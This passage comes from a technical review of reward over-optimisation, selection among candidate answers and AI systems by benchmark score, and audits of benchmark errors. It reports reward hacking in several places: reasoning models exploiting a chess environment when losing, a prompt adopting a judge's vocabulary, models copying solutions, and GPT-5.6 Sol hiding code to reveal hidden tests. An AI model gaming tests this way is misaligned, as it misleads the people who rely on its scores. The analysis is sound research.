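The rule recovered about 30% to 45% of the accuracy lost after 32 draws. Across all problems, it changed accuracy by −0.1 to +0.7 percentage points and used 21% to 32% fewer draws. Always stopping at 32 would have been better on the problems in the table but worse overall. With Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, accuracy across all problems was 32.6% at 32 draws and 37.3% at 8,192.

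One reason for the partial recovery is that the turnover scale can be far larger than the best n (100 times larger in an earlier example), so the search can stop much too late even with a perfect fit.

The rule can also mistake the component containing wrong answers for the one containing right answers. If wrong answers have both the higher mean and the wider spread, the rule never stops, although accuracy falls from the start. If they have the higher mean but the narrower spread, it may stop before right answers predominate in the upper tail. Yano and colleagues found this second pattern in 1.4% of problem instances. Requiring the two means to differ by at least one point would reduce that to 0.4%, while keeping about 81% of the instances in which stopping could help. More fundamentally, the two components may not correspond to right and wrong answers, because the fit will find two groups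 even if every answer to a prompt is wrong.

### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which a policy changes each answer's probability, whereas the chi-squared divergence averages the factor itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1

The policy that gained 15 units of reward at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about one million. A chi-squared penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001 would subtract about 1,000 units from the policy's reward.

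The chi-squared divergence also limits how far the error can grow. Hsu and colleagues use this in a bound on the gap between the selected policy and the best possible one. The bound includes the term

√(1 + χ²(π ‖ π₀)) · ε

where ε is the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under π can be no larger than this, regardless of which answers have the errors.

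Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues prove a more direct guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* (2025). Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true value under the reference policy, and measure all gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then, if ρ is positive,

gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))/ρ

This follows from splitting the standardised proxy score into ρ times the standardised true value and a remainder that is uncorrelated with true value. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), so its average can rise by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²). Any further rise in the proxy must come from a rise in true value. The result requires finite variances but no other assumption about tails, and it holds even if the error depends on true value.

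The guaranteed gain can be much smaller than the real one. Best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of n²/(2n − 1) − 1. For Gaussian scores with a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain in true value is 0.71 standard deviations at n = 8 and 0.41 at n = 32, but no gain is guaranteed at n = 64. If true value and error are jointly Gaussian, the real gain is 1.28 standard deviations at n = 8 and keeps rising with n. A developer who stopped at the last guaranteed improvement could therefore miss a large benefit. Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared penalties worked better than KL penalties in four realistic settings, including RLHF.

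The policy that maximises E[U] − λ · χ²(π ‖ π₀) multiplies each answer's probability by

1 + (U − E[U])/(2λ)

and drops answers for which this would be negative. The weight rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. As long as λ is large enough that no weight reaches zero, the average true value is

E[V] + Cov(U, V)/(2λ)

Mild optimisation therefore helps exactly when the proxy and true value have a positive covariance, however heavy the tails.

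With a smaller λ, the policy stops producing low-scoring answers and concentrates on the highest-scoring ones, where dependent errors can do the same harm as before. In the maths example where wrong answers have the wider Gaussian errors, the share of right answers rises from 50% to 59% at λ = 0.85, returns to 50% at about λ = 0.2 and falls to 33% at λ = 0.06. The best result under a KL penalty was 54%, so the chi-squared penalty does better here if the developer chooses λ well.

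### Pessimistic sampling and Best-of-Tails

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang and colleagues apply the same linear weighting without retraining. Their method, inference-time pessimism, samples answers from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that depends on its weight. Drawing more answers brings the result closer to a fixed target distribution, whereas in best-of-n it pushes the selection further into the tail. Huang and colleagues prove that the method's performance does not degrade as the number of draws grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Yu, Wu and Block consider the method too conservative and note that it struggled to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n for most combinations of language model and reward model.

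Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues, moves between exponential and linear weighting. It uses a family of divergences whose corresponding weights have the form

(1 + (α − 1) · x)^(1/(α − 1))

where x is the score divided by a strength parameter. As α approaches 1 this becomes eˣ, the weighting under a KL penalty, and at α = 2 it is 1 + x. An answer with x = 10 gets 148 times the weight of one with x = 5 in the first case and 1.8 times in the second. At α = 1.5, the ratio is 2.9.

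The tail estimate for each prompt determines the weighting within this range. The method strongly favours high-scoring answers when they are rare, because a cautious rule would seldom find them, and moves towards linear weighting when many answers score near the top. Hsu and colleagues report that it outperforms fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human-preference tests.

This adjustment could backfire when the error is heavy-tailed in the sense of the Goodhart theorems. Suppose a few answers receive enormous scores because of a glitch. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 then puts ordinary answers near 0 and only the glitched answers near 1. High scores look rare as a result, so the method strongly favours the glitched answers.

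### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Inference-time pessimism changes the distribution of answers, whereas the method of Yu and colleagues lowers the scores of particular answers. It assumes that a reward model makes its worst errors on answers unlike those it was trained on. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using ordinary answers from the language model. The prediction should be accurate for familiar answers and poor for unusual ones, so the adjusted score is

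U − λ · ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²

where T(y) is the reward model's representation of answer y and P(y) is the prediction. Training the predictor takes prompts and sampled answers but no correctness labels.

Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear setting and under strong assumptions, the advantage over best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(ln n). In their main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Each cell gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at n = 512, in per cent.

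| Test | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The combined score reduced the decline on all three tests, but accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, still fell by 7.5 percentage points. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best.

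Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000 even though the answer lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions offer only a few options, so guessing would score well above 1.7%, which suggests that many of the answers the reward model chose failed because of their format. The experiment does not separate this effect from better judgement of the reasoning.

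The choice of network also matters. Predicting the features of a random network, as is standard for this technique in reinforcement learning, gave at most 74.9% on GSM8K at n = 512. Larger predictors fitted the reward model's features more closely but generally selected worse answers, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

A familiarity penalty cannot catch errors on answers that look ordinary. In Gui's data, the wrong Python programs that reward models scored highly were slightly more polished than other wrong programs, so they might look familiar. The penalty will also lower the score of an excellent answer that takes an unusual approach.

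### Reward-model ensembles

Another way to find unreliable scores is to train several reward models and compare them. The developer can use their average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues found that the last two methods nearly eliminated over-optimisation under best-of-n, though they used a gold reward model as the true value.

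The choice between averaging reward models' scores and taking the minimum matters when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose five reward models have independent errors with the tail 1/x³. One model's error exceeds 10 once in 1,000 answers. The average of the five errors exceeds 10 about once in 17,000 answers, usually because a single model has a very large error, and its tail still falls like 1/x³. The minimum exceeds 10 only when all five errors do, which happens once in 10¹⁵ answers. Taking the minimum therefore removes almost all large independent overestimates, but a single model that underrates a good answer can prevent its selection.

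Averaging reward models or taking their minimum does not remove errors that the models share. If each error is the sum of a shared part with variance s² and an independent part with variance t², the average of k models has an error variance of s² + t²/k. Adding models shrinks only the second term, and the minimum also retains the shared part. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues observed this problem in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. But some forms of reward hacking survived because every member made similar mistakes. Low disagreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a high score is correct.

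### Labels and tail assumptions

Labels give the most direct protection, and a developer can limit the number needed by labelling only the winning answers. For example, a developer who labels the winning answers to 400 prompts at a given n can estimate the share that are right to within about five percentage points. Most methods that avoid labels rely instead on an assumption about which high scores are wrong.

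| Method | Needs labelled answers | Assumes a tail shape |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | To place the cap | No |
| Quantilisation | Not for the cost bound, but to find the best q | No |
| Budget cap | Yes | No, but covers only the numbers of draws tested |
| HedgeTune, including for Best-of-Poisson | Yes | No, but the calibration curve should turn only once |
| Yano's stopping rule | No | Yes, Gaussian scores for right and wrong answers |
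| Chi-squared penalty | To estimate the correlation and set λ | Only finite variances |
| Best-of-Tails | No | Yes, for scores near their maximum |
| Familiarity penalty | To set its weight | No, but errors should be larger on unfamiliar answers |
| Ensembles | None beyond those used in training | No, but large errors should differ between models |

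## Choosing AI systems by benchmark score

Most candidates so far have been single answers from one language model, but developers also use scores to choose between whole systems, and U = V + X applies there too. Here the proxy score U is the system's result on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an automatic or human scorer. The true value V is how well the system does the work its users give it.

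| What the developer chooses | Candidates | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Copies of a model from different points in one training run | Nearly all their training |
| Data mixture | Models trained on different blends of text | The design and often most of the data |
| Prompt | Different standing instructions | The model |
| Test harness | Different software for running the model, supplying tools and reading its answers | The model |
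| Submitted variant | Finished versions, of which the developer publishes one | The base model |

A team that tries five data mixtures, four checkpoints of each mixture and ten prompts on each checkpoint has compared 200 candidates, even if it reports only one score.

### What sets the selection pressure

Two hundred related candidates exert less pressure than 200 unrelated ones. Suppose k variants are equally good, their score errors have a standard deviation of σ, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The shared part of the error raises or lowers all the variants together, so it cannot affect which one wins. On average, the winner's score overstates its ability by

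σ · √(1 − ρ) · mₖ

where mₖ is the average highest value among k independent standard normal draws. For 27 variants, mₖ is 2.0, so the overstatement is 2.0σ if the errors are independent and 0.63σ if ρ = 0.9.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many unseen variants a developer could have tried before a published lead stops being convincing. In their scenarios, 27 correlated variants require the same margin as 5 to 19 independent ones. The answer depends on the correlation ρ, which outsiders cannot observe and can easily misjudge. In one family of fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the test questions. But the ranking score gave equal weight to two benchmarks, one with 14,042 questions and the other with 1,319. The smaller benchmark contributed 91% of that score's sampling variance, and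 the score's correlation was only 0.46. By the formula above, the winner's overstatement is then 2.3 times what the pooled figure suggests. Resampling whole subjects in the larger benchmark, instead of single questions, raised the correlation to 0.92, so the result also depends on whether the choice of subjects counts as luck.

Sampling luck of this kind usually has a modest effect. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that it inflates the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests systems on 500 programming tasks, they estimate 0.9 points. This is slightly more than the median rise in the top score there in 2025, which was 0.8 points, so a narrow lead may be due to luck. Adding questions to a benchmark reduces this inflation. A leaked answer key or a flaw in the scorer can inflate scores far more,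 and adding questions with the same defect won't remove that error.

### Why adapting to a benchmark is different

Choosing the best of n independent candidate systems can make a rare behaviour at most n times as likely, just as best-of-n does for single answers. If one variant in 1,000 exploits the scorer, a developer who picks the best of 27 will choose such a variant at most 2.7% of the time. Training on the benchmark, or on a signal much like it, has no such limit and can turn a rare behaviour into the model's usual one.

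Repeated revision falls between the two. Suppose a developer makes ten random changes to a prompt, keeps the best version, and makes ten more changes to that, for ten rounds. This takes 100 evaluations, as many as a single best-of-100 selection. But the limits on the separate rounds multiply, as they do when an agent quantilises step by step, so the combined limit offers almost no protection.

Developers use revision because it also accumulates real improvements. Suppose each change adds an independent standard normal amount to skill and an error with standard deviation 0.3 to the score. Ten rounds of best-of-ten then raise skill by 14.7 units and add 1.3 units of error, while one round of best-of-100 raises skill by 2.4 units and adds 0.2 units of error. Revision therefore does better as long as errors stay small and light-tailed.

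A one-off exploit would not stop this progress. If a change earns five undeserved points and every later version inherits them, the developer loses about one round of improvement, and after that the exploit no longer affects the choice between versions. The final score still misleads anyone comparing it with another developer's. An exploit that can grow is worse, because each round can raise the score by exploiting the scorer a little more.

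Wahi describes a production system whose revised prompt had to satisfy an automated judge. The new prompt raised the judge's pass rate for one criterion, whether the system's explanations matched the expected rationale, from 23.1% to 80.0%. It did so by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. A persistent prompt applies such a shortcut to every later input, although people can read the prompt and change it back.

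Yang and Chen's guarantee covers only a fixed family of candidates. A developer can choose among them by a private score, but the guarantee does not cover new candidates created in response to benchmark results.

### Where rare, large errors come from

One source is test items that a model saw in training. Suppose a model can solve a share a of the tasks by its own ability and has memorised the answers to a random share c of them. Its expected score is

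a + c · (1 − a)

A model that can solve 40% of the tasks gains 12 points from having seen a fifth of them. With 500 tasks, that gain is more than five times the standard deviation of the sampling noise in its score. A model that can solve 80% gains only 4 points, because it would have got most of the leaked tasks right anyway. The error therefore depends on true value and favours weaker models.

This dependence alone cannot make selection worse than the baseline. For any given c, a more able model still scores higher, so if leaks are equally common among good and bad candidates, greater ability never lowers the chance of being chosen. The danger is greater if weak candidates are more likely to have seen the test, for example because carelessly filtered training data both makes a model worse and contains the test answers.

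Faulty tests are another source of error. A programming test may accept a wrong solution or reject a right one, and an answer key may contain mistakes. These faults matter when they benefit only some candidates, for example when one model's answers happen to match a wrong key.

The scorer may also misclassify what a system did. In October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a correction to a score for how reliably agents use the command line. The old rules sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures, and missed errors that chained commands hid. A language model now judges each command by its purpose and outcome, which fixes these faults but may introduce others.

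Finally, a system can get a high score without doing the task. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes a boat-racing agent that circled to collect checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race. It also cites tests in which reasoning models, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the environment once they seemed to be losing. The scorer recorded these games as wins, so the scoring errors were as large as the scale allowed.

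### One inflated candidate in a hundred

A small calculation shows how such errors affect the choice of a system. Suppose candidates' skill is standard normal, and each score is skill plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. One candidate in 100, regardless of skill, also has its score inflated by 5 points. The correlation between score and skill is still 0.86. The table gives the expected skill of the top-scoring candidate, with and without the inflation.

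| Candidates | Chance that at least one is inflated | Winner's skill | Winner's skill with no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.48 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.08 | 2.40 |
| 250 | 92% | 0.83 | 2.70 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 1.44 | 3.10 |
| 10,000 | almost certain | 2.40 | 3.69 |

With 100 candidates, there is a 37% chance that no candidate's score is inflated, and the winner's skill then averages 2.40. There is also a 37% chance that exactly one score is inflated. That candidate nearly always wins, and because the inflation is unrelated to skill, the winner is then barely better than a random choice. The best number of candidates is about 25. Beyond that, the winner's average skill falls until there are around 250 candidates, when there is almost always at least one inflated score but seldom more than a few.

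With 1,000 candidates, about ten have scores inflated by 5 points. Since the inflation is the same for all of them, the most skilled of the ten usually has the highest score. With 10,000 candidates, the top scorer is in effect the most skilled of about 100 inflated ones, so it is as skilled as the best of 100 candidates would be with no inflation.

The same pattern appears in the scores. A candidate with a score of 3 has an expected skill of 2.3. At a score of 4, inflation is the more likely explanation, and expected skill is −0.5, which is below average. Expected skill returns to 2.3 only at a score of about 7.5.

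Bounded inflation thus acts like a heavy tail over the range where a higher score mostly means a higher chance of inflation. Under a power law, that range never ends, because larger errors are always possible. Here errors much above 5 do not occur, so once the error reaches about that size, only greater skill can raise the score further. The error is light-tailed, but its density is not log-concave.

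A developer cannot count on the recovery. Few can afford to train 1,000 models, though many could test 1,000 prompts. The recovery also depends on all the inflated candidates having the same advantage. If the inflation averaged 5 points but varied with a standard deviation of 2, the winner among 1,000 candidates would have an expected skill of only 0.67, because differences in inflation would mostly decide which inflated candidate won. Many benchmarks also have a maximum score. If every inflated candidate reached 100%, they would tie, and comparing more candidates would not separate them.

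### A recommender tuned for the wrong user

In the example above, the error is a random number added to the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a test that gets one fact about the users wrong.

An algorithm recommends content, which the simulation represents as a number, to a user whose ideal is 0.2. It starts at 0. After each recommendation the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the algorithm moves that way by ω/t, where t is the round and ω is a step size. The candidate algorithms differ only in ω. The user's requests follow a preference that drifts towards whatever they have already seen:

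θₜ = (α · 0.2 + the sum of the first t recommendations)/(α + t)

A user with a small α is easily influenced. The test assumes α = 50, but the users after deployment have α = 5.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 step sizes and scored each resulting algorithm over 100 rounds. The test score and the true score correlated at 0.8. The algorithm with the highest test score (ω = 0.19) scored 61,099 on the test but only 986 with the real user. The highest score with the real user was 56,539, from the algorithm with ω = 0.31.

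The winner fails because its first recommendations are mostly too low. They pull the real user's preference down, and the requests and recommendations then settle near 0.16. The test user's preference is firmer, so the same algorithm returns to almost 0.2. With the larger step size, early recommendations that are too high roughly cancel those that are too low.

The 57-fold difference in score makes the recommendations seem further apart than they are. A recommendation at distance d from the ideal scores 1/(0.00001 + d²), which is about 53,000 at a distance of 0.003 and 620 at 0.04. (The paper's printed formula uses the distance from the drifting preference and adds up the rounds, but its results fit the distance from the fixed ideal, averaged over the rounds, which gives about 1,000 for the test's winner.) A scoring rule that rose less steeply near the ideal would show a much smaller loss.

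El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. They report no average for all 100,000 algorithms, so their result does not show whether the winner did worse than a random choice. But it does show that the top-scoring algorithm can be a very poor choice even when the correlation across all candidates is 0.8.

The best algorithm for the real user got the same score, 56,539, with that user and on the test, presumably because the two users made the same requests and so saw the same content. That score was only 7% below the winning test score, so a developer who tried a varied shortlist of high scorers on real users would have had a good chance of finding something much better than the winner.

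### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection among variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores using Bradley–Terry, a statistical model of pairwise contests. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

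Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many private variants and could choose to publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, in the run-up to Meta's Llama 4 release. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

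They also tested the effect directly by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In simulations, the expected top score rose with the number of variants, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for the increase: about 50 points for 20 variants in the text and about 100 points for 10 in a summary.

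In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024. It attributed the gap between the two scores for the identical model to ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. It estimated the bias from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said that this bias disappears as new votes come in after release.

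A companion note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation does not separate two reasons why variants' scores differ. Some variants really are better, and helping developers find them is one purpose of a benchmark. Scores also differ by chance, and only that part of the difference is bias.

The operators are right about the size of the chance component. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score based on n votes is about 347/√n points. At 3,000 votes that is 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would overstate its score by about 14, close to the operators' figure. At 1,000 votes, the minimum for listing a model, the overstatement would be about 25. The 17-point gap in the identical-model experiment is also consistent with this estimate, since it is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference. But Singh and colleagues need only show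 that chance can separate two identical entries by several places, and their experiment does show this.

The simulated gains depend mostly on how much the variants' scores are assumed to vary. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a 100-point gain from 10 variants requires 65. If 3,000 votes leave 6 points of noise, about 95% of the 50-point gain would be a real advantage with Arena's voters.

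However, a model can have a real advantage with Arena's voters without performing better in use. Fresh votes remove sampling noise, but they cannot remove the error that arises when voters prefer something other than what users need. Before the dispute, Meta had entered a Llama 4 variant that differed from the version it released. Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that Meta should have made clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." More votes on the variant would have made the estimate of its popularity more precise without showing how popular the released version was.

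Private testing also supplies training data. Singh and colleagues report that running three variants instead of one raised the share of Arena prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. When they fine-tuned models, raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts similar to Arena's, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena's operators object that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result is not evidence about human votes.

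Singh and colleagues rely on a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard and Arena scores. That correlation may not hold for models tuned to this kind of data, because optimising for any proxy can weaken its correlation with the target. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such data raises scores on similar prompts, but weak evidence of how much it raises scores on Arena itself.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result and limit how many variants each provider could test at a time, for example to three. The operators did neither. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, the score of a model tested before release is marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This addresses sampling luck but not the adaptation of models to the voters. Arena kept the rule in April 2026, along with permission to test multiple variants, and it still shares conversation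 data with the providers of unreleased models.

### An argument for limiting optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws a much broader conclusion from the same theory, that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how far they optimise. The argument has four steps:

1. Training never fully achieves its stated objective. The model cannot represent every function, the training data are only a sample, and the training procedure stops before reaching the best solution.
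2. The stated objective is itself only a proxy, because nobody can write down everything that people want from a general-purpose system.
3. Strong optimisation of such a proxy plausibly becomes harmful by default, and nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins.
4. Capable agents tend to acquire resources and resist correction whatever their goals, so this failure could lead to an irreversible loss of control.

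The first two steps are correct but establish little, because almost every measure people use contains some error. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which the mathematics only partly supports. *Take Goodhart Seriously* states that avoiding harm requires the error to have a thinner tail than true value. This is false for independent errors. If true value lies between 0 and 1 and the error is Gaussian, the error has the heavier tail, yet harder selection still raises true value towards its maximum. A thinner tail isn't sufficient to avoid harm either, because errors that depend on true value can cause harm without a heavy tail.

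The paper also predicts that behaviour will become "progressively opposed to what was intended," which is a worse harm than most of the theorems imply. Independent heavy-tailed error only returns results to baseline, which wastes effort but does not reverse the goal. Dependent errors can do worse, but the theorem about unlimited loss relies on an example in which no selector could get far below baseline.

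These theorems describe selecting harder from a fixed distribution, but developers often improve a system by changing the distribution, with better data or a larger model. This can raise true value even when selecting harder from the old distribution would not.

The claim that nobody can locate the turning point is partly right. The paper's argument is that nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so nobody can know the tail of the error. But people can judge individual results without a formula, and for tasks with checkable answers Gui and colleagues measured where selection stopped helping. Their limit on what testing can reveal does support a weaker version of the claim, for selection much stricter than anyone has tested.

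The same uncertainty makes the proposed limit hard to set. *Take Goodhart Seriously* suggests stopping a safe margin before over-optimisation begins, or restricting the model's capacity. Nobody can measure that margin without knowing where over-optimisation begins, and a model with less capacity has a larger error of the kind described in the first step. A more workable rule would be to optimise no harder than the level at which people have checked the winning systems, and to check again before going further.

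The fourth step depends on assumptions about how capable agents behave. The theorems on selection do not cover these assumptions, and some philosophers dispute them. If the assumptions hold, the main reason for caution is that some errors may be irreversible. A developer who picks the wrong checkpoint can go back to the previous one, so even a fairly high chance of passing the turning point is tolerable. If an error could not be undone, a much smaller chance would justify stopping early, whatever the shape of the tail.

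## How large benchmark errors are, and whether rankings survive retesting

Since 2025, several organisations have tried to measure the errors in benchmark scores, which matter to developers who use those scores to choose a system. The results are easy to misread because errors can be frequent without being large, and even frequent, large errors can leave the top-ranked system unchanged. The theory of selection concerns errors concentrated among the top scorers.

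Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks have faulty tests that reject every solution. A system that can solve 80% of tasks then scores 56%, and one that can solve 70% scores 49%. Both scores are too low, but the better system still ranks first. Now suppose the weaker system's training data revealed what half of the faulty tests require. It passes those tasks too, scores 64% and ranks first.

### Tests that reject correct work

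In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, its 500-task benchmark from 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and the reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Most often, the tests required something that the task description did not mention. For example, one task's tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the description.

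The 59.4% fault rate applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because they were hard. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 tasks. So errors are frequent, but they mostly lower scores, which cannot move the affected system to the top of the ranking.

However, a model that remembers the answers can pass the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, and correctly identified it as part of a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, while the best score on the benchmark had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. Memory could therefore account for a lead as large as six months of progress, though OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 31 solutions depended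 on it.

OpenAI also probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI concludes that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training. That is plausible, but OpenAI did not measure how many points each model gained from this exposure, so we can't tell from its audit whether the leading models gained more than the rest.

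OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Most of the faults again lower scores. Tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which raise scores, were the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

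These figures are hard to reconcile with the top score, which had reached 80.3%. Even excluding tasks whose tests are too lenient, 23% to 25% of the tasks have faults that should make correct solutions fail or mislead a model. If those faults were always fatal, no system could score above 77%. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 4 or 5 points' worth of faulty tasks. Some of the faults may be mild, or the model may have guessed or memorised what the hidden tests required. Of these explanations, only memorisation would mean the model had an unfair advantage.

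FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had even more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and cautiously allowed for 10%, so assumed error rates for unaudited benchmarks deserve little trust.

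Correcting FrontierMath's errors raised scores but left model rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). One would expect this if every model that solves a problem with a wrong answer key loses the same point.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a December 2026 study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the questions, which is a minimum because other keys may also be wrong. The models' shared answer was correct for 61 of the 69 disputed questions.

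### Tests that accept wrong work

Lenient tests are more dangerous for selection, because they raise scores. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for them in SWE-benchVerified. They had a language model write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. Then they had a model write subtly wrong solutions that still passed every test, and added tests to catch those. The 30 leading agents had 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (19.8%) failed the stricter ones.

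The table gives the results for the four agents with the highest original scores. The averages in the last row follow from the totals.

| Agent | Original score | Stricter tests | Loss in points | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 16.6 | 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 12.0 | 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 15.6 | 8 |
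| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 13.0 | 3 |
| Average of all 30 | 73.6% | 59.0% | 14.6 | |

The error is frequent and large, but not concentrated among the top-ranked agents. The four leaders lost 14.3 points on average, slightly less than the whole group. The original winner lost two points more than average, which is unsurprising for an agent that came first in a close field. A developer who chose it based on the flawed benchmark would still have done 3.2 points better than with a random choice among the 30, about half the 6.4-point gain from the best possible choice.

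Some of the rejections are open to dispute. In one task, 25 solutions failed because they did not convert a password to text, which matters only if someone supplies a password that isn't text already. Yu, Cao and colleagues also re-examined only solutions that passed, so they found tests that were too lenient but couldn't credit an agent with correct work that the original tests rejected. OpenAI found tests that were too strict when it studied the tasks that models fail, and the same benchmark can have both problems.

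The number of ranks that changed is a poor measure of the size of an error. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to add tests and fix the software that reads their results, changed 24.4% of the rankings on SWE-bench Verified and 40.9% on a smaller version, SWE-bench Lite. But neighbouring agents often have very close scores. The top two on the original Verified leaderboard were 0.8 points apart, or four tasks out of 500, so a few corrections can reorder them.

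Individual systems can lose far more. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a 2024 study in which researchers removed successes that came from leaked solutions or weak tests. The success rate of one SWE-agent configuration on the original SWE-bench fell by about two-thirds, from about 12.5% to about 4%. A result for one configuration can't show whether higher scores were more inflated.

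Copying is closer to the case the theory warns about, because only some systems do it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, had already stopped using SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Geeky Gadgets' *AI Benchmarks*, a weaker, second-hand source, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell 14% under stricter conditions such as no internet access, and that GPT models' scores fell less. If the figures are right, the inflation differs enough between models to change the order of those with close scores.

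### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

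| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
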